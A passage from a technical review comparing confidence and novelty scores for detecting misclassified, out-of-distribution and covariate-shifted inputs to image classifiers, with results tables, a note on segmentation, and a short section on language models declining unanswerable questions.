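| Softmax baseline | 90.4% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 52% | 43% |
| Entropy | 90.1% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 38% |
| SIRC | about 90% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 54% | 30% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% | 90.5% | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 78% | 38% |

The last two columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. SIRC is clearly ahead on the pooled task, though about a third of its gain over the baseline comes from using entropy instead of the highest probability.

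ViM also uses the residual but adds it directly to Energy, which makes it fragile. On colonoscopy images, where the residual was worse than guessing, ViM accepted 45%, compared with 14% for Energy alone. SIRC accepted 18%, almost the same as entropy alone.

By these averages, SIRC overtakes the softmax baseline when the share of novel inputs reaches about 3% or 4%, while Energy does so only at 60%. Xia and Bouganis also found that SIRC did worse than the baseline only when wrong predictions accounted for nearly all of the risk.

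The averages somewhat overstate SIRC's gain over the baseline, because one of the nine novel datasets is random noise. SIRC raised $a_{CO}$ on that dataset from 89% to 99%, which accounts for nearly half of the average gain. On the other eight, the gain averages 1.4 points. On the near novel images from ImageNet, it is only 0.3 points, and novel inputs would have to make up 20% to 28% of all inputs for SIRC to beat the baseline. All the networks in the study were convolutional.

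### Newer scores and pretrained networks

Three more recent studies cover far more scores and networks. The broadest is by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, who extended the FD-Shifts protocol to 22 scores. The other two are the papers by Shin and Kim and by Kalita and Singh, both from October 2026. None of the three pools misclassified and novel inputs:

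| Study | Failures tested | Metric | Main networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | Misclassified and novel inputs, separately | AURC and AUGRC | A small convolutional network and a fine-tuned vision transformer |
| Shin and Kim | Misclassified inputs under covariate shift | Excess AURC, AUGRC and AUROC | Five pretrained ImageNet networks |
| Kalita and Singh | Misclassified inputs, plus deliberate attacks | AUROC | Convolutional networks and vision transformers |

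Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier confirmed the older result for wrong predictions. For both types of network, the scores that best detected errors on familiar images were simple functions of the class probabilities, including the softmax baseline and an entropy-like score called GEN.

Different scores did best on novel inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the novel datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space. For the convolutional network, Energy and the highest logit did best on the near group. On the more distant groups, the best scores were those that compare an image's features with those of each class or with the boundaries between classes. For the vision transformer, no score clearly won on the near group. The best scores on the middle and far groups were mostly those that measure how poorly the main directions of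 the training data reproduce an image's features.

Mahalanobis distance, the leading novelty score in FD-Shifts, was rarely in the top group on these small-image datasets, even in an improved version that normalises the features first. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because many of the scores that beat Mahalanobis distance here weren't in FD-Shifts, and the novel datasets are different. On ImageNet, the improved version was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other.

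Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include a score in a top group if pairwise tests can't distinguish it from the winner, but they didn't correct those tests for the large number of comparisons. The correction would keep every reported member and might add others, so the exclusion of the softmax baseline is less certain than the inclusion of the reported members.

They also tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from the network alone. In many well-trained classifiers, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average and line up with the weights of the last layer, a pattern known as neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured it in eight ways on the training data, learned which scores went with which values, and applied the result to a different convolutional network. They report how far the best score on the shortlist falls short of the best score overall, in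 AUGRC × 1000:

| Novel inputs | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best single fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The paper's main result is a reduction of 55% to 80% compared with the best fixed score. But this figure is based on whichever of the shortlist's roughly eight scores does best on the test, while someone using the shortlist would still have to pick one. Random shortlists also beat the fixed score on this measure, so roughly half or more of the gain comes from taking the best of about eight scores. For vision transformers and a collection of ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

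#### Pretrained networks under covariate shift

Shin and Kim tested whether the softmax baseline holds up when pretrained networks meet corrupted, stylised and unusually difficult photographs. On average over 77 such shifts, it beat every standalone novelty detector in the comparison on the three networks below. The figures are excess AURC × 1000:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
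|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| SIRC with residual | 60.1 | 59.3 | 83.1 |
| TrustScore | 69.3 | 62.7 | 89.6 |
| fDBD | 76.8 | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| Energy | 97.6 | 112.4 | 182.4 |
| ViM | 128.8 | 94.0 | 123.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 320.1 | 77.6 | 109.7 |

(TrustScore is designed for wrong predictions and checks whether an image's nearest training neighbours have the predicted class. fDBD measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries.)

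A detector's standing can change completely with the choice of classifier. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 81% on ConvNeXt-B but only 42% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where it ranked wrong predictions above correct ones more often than not. One exception to the baseline's lead came from outside ImageNet, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where fDBD's average AUROC was about one point higher with both networks that Shin and Kim tried.

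SIRC did less well here than in its own paper. Across five networks, it matched or beat the softmax baseline in 289 of 385 tests, but it was worse on average for ViT-B/16. The mix of test images may explain the difference. Xia and Bouganis tested familiar and novel images, and low confidence is always right for a novel image with unusual features. A blurred or stylised photograph can also have unusual features, and SIRC then lowers its confidence even if the label is correct.

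The results also depend on the metric. The count of 289 tests is based on excess AURC, and it drops to 215 with AUROC. The difference is much larger for TrustScore, which matches or beats the baseline in 130 tests by excess AURC but in only 17 by AUROC. AUGRC would agree with AUROC, because each test compares scores for the same classifier. So in at least 113 of the 385 tests, whether TrustScore is worse than the baseline depends only on how heavily the metric weights the most confident predictions.

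Shin and Kim's own two-score method did no worse than the softmax baseline in nearly all of these tests, and it helped most where the baseline was weakest. They compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. On unshifted images, the baseline's AUROC was 87.8% for the first version and 86.5% for the other. Under shift, adding the second score gained 0.08 points for the first version and 0.42 for the other. So the room for improvement depends on fine-tuning as well as on the pretrained network.

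#### Checking whether a prediction survives small changes

Kalita and Singh tested a score based on how stable a prediction is when the image changes slightly. They altered each image in six ways, including rotation, brightening and blurring, and measured how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence moved. On unaltered test images, the score was worse than the softmax baseline at detecting wrong predictions in every family of models. For convolutional networks used without further training, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

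They also explain why. Let the margin be the gap between the two highest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the change in all the logits when someone alters the image. The label can change only if

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

If the logits are 4 for ape and 1 for bear, the margin is 3, and a blur must move the logits by at least 3/√2, or about 2.1, to change the label. Since the original output already contains the margin, perturbing the image adds information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh measured this and got an AUROC of 0.515, where guessing gives 0.5.

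The exceptions occur when the original confidence is misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin, but the gain didn't extend to kinds of shift outside the training data. The score also helped detect adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an image very slightly to fool the classifier. It separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the softmax baseline. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but then fools the classifier much less often.

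Some wrong predictions are also very stable. On a set of retinal scans, many wrong labels stayed the same under all six changes, even after Kalita and Singh trained the whole network on that kind of scan. One cause was a difference in class proportions between the training and test data. Correcting for this removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and average consistency.

### Medical images

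Results for wrong predictions and novel inputs also differ in medical imaging. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that no score beat the softmax baseline across all failure sources in a study by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), while scores based on internal features led on OpenMIBOOD, a set of medical benchmarks. These findings are compatible because the study tested whether a score detects a classifier's failures, whereas OpenMIBOOD tests the detection of out-of-distribution images. Feature-based scores often do best at that task elsewhere too.

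### Segmentation and language models

For a system that outlines tumours in scans, the AUGRC can use the size of each error instead of a failure label. The Dice score, a common measure of accuracy, is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. If the system marks 100 pixels, the tumour covers 80 and they share 60, the Dice score is 120/180, or 0.67, and the error is 0.33. Traub and colleagues warn that the AURC's heavy weighting of confident failures may be a bigger problem for such systems, because their errors vary more in size. Novel inputs also work differently, because the system can still be right about a scan with no tumour by marking nothing, whereas a classifier of apes and bears has no right answer for a meerkat.

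For language models that can decline to answer, wrong answers correspond to misclassified inputs and unanswerable questions to novel ones. The share of unanswerable questions matters as much as the share of novel inputs does for images. In *UtilityBench*, where half of the questions are unanswerable, the unanswerable questions that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to answer made up 19% of all questions, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. If only one question in 20 were unanswerable and each model answered and declined each type of question at the same rates, those figures would fall to 1.9% and 0.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol would answer 71% of all questions correctly, compared with 59% for Gemini.

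Language models also face covariate shift. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied selective question answering on questions from a different domain than the training data. Xia and Bouganis treat this as a separate problem from their own because the model may still answer such questions correctly. A score that rejects every unfamiliar question would therefore reject some correct answers, as Mahalanobis distance probably does with unseen varieties of a trained class.
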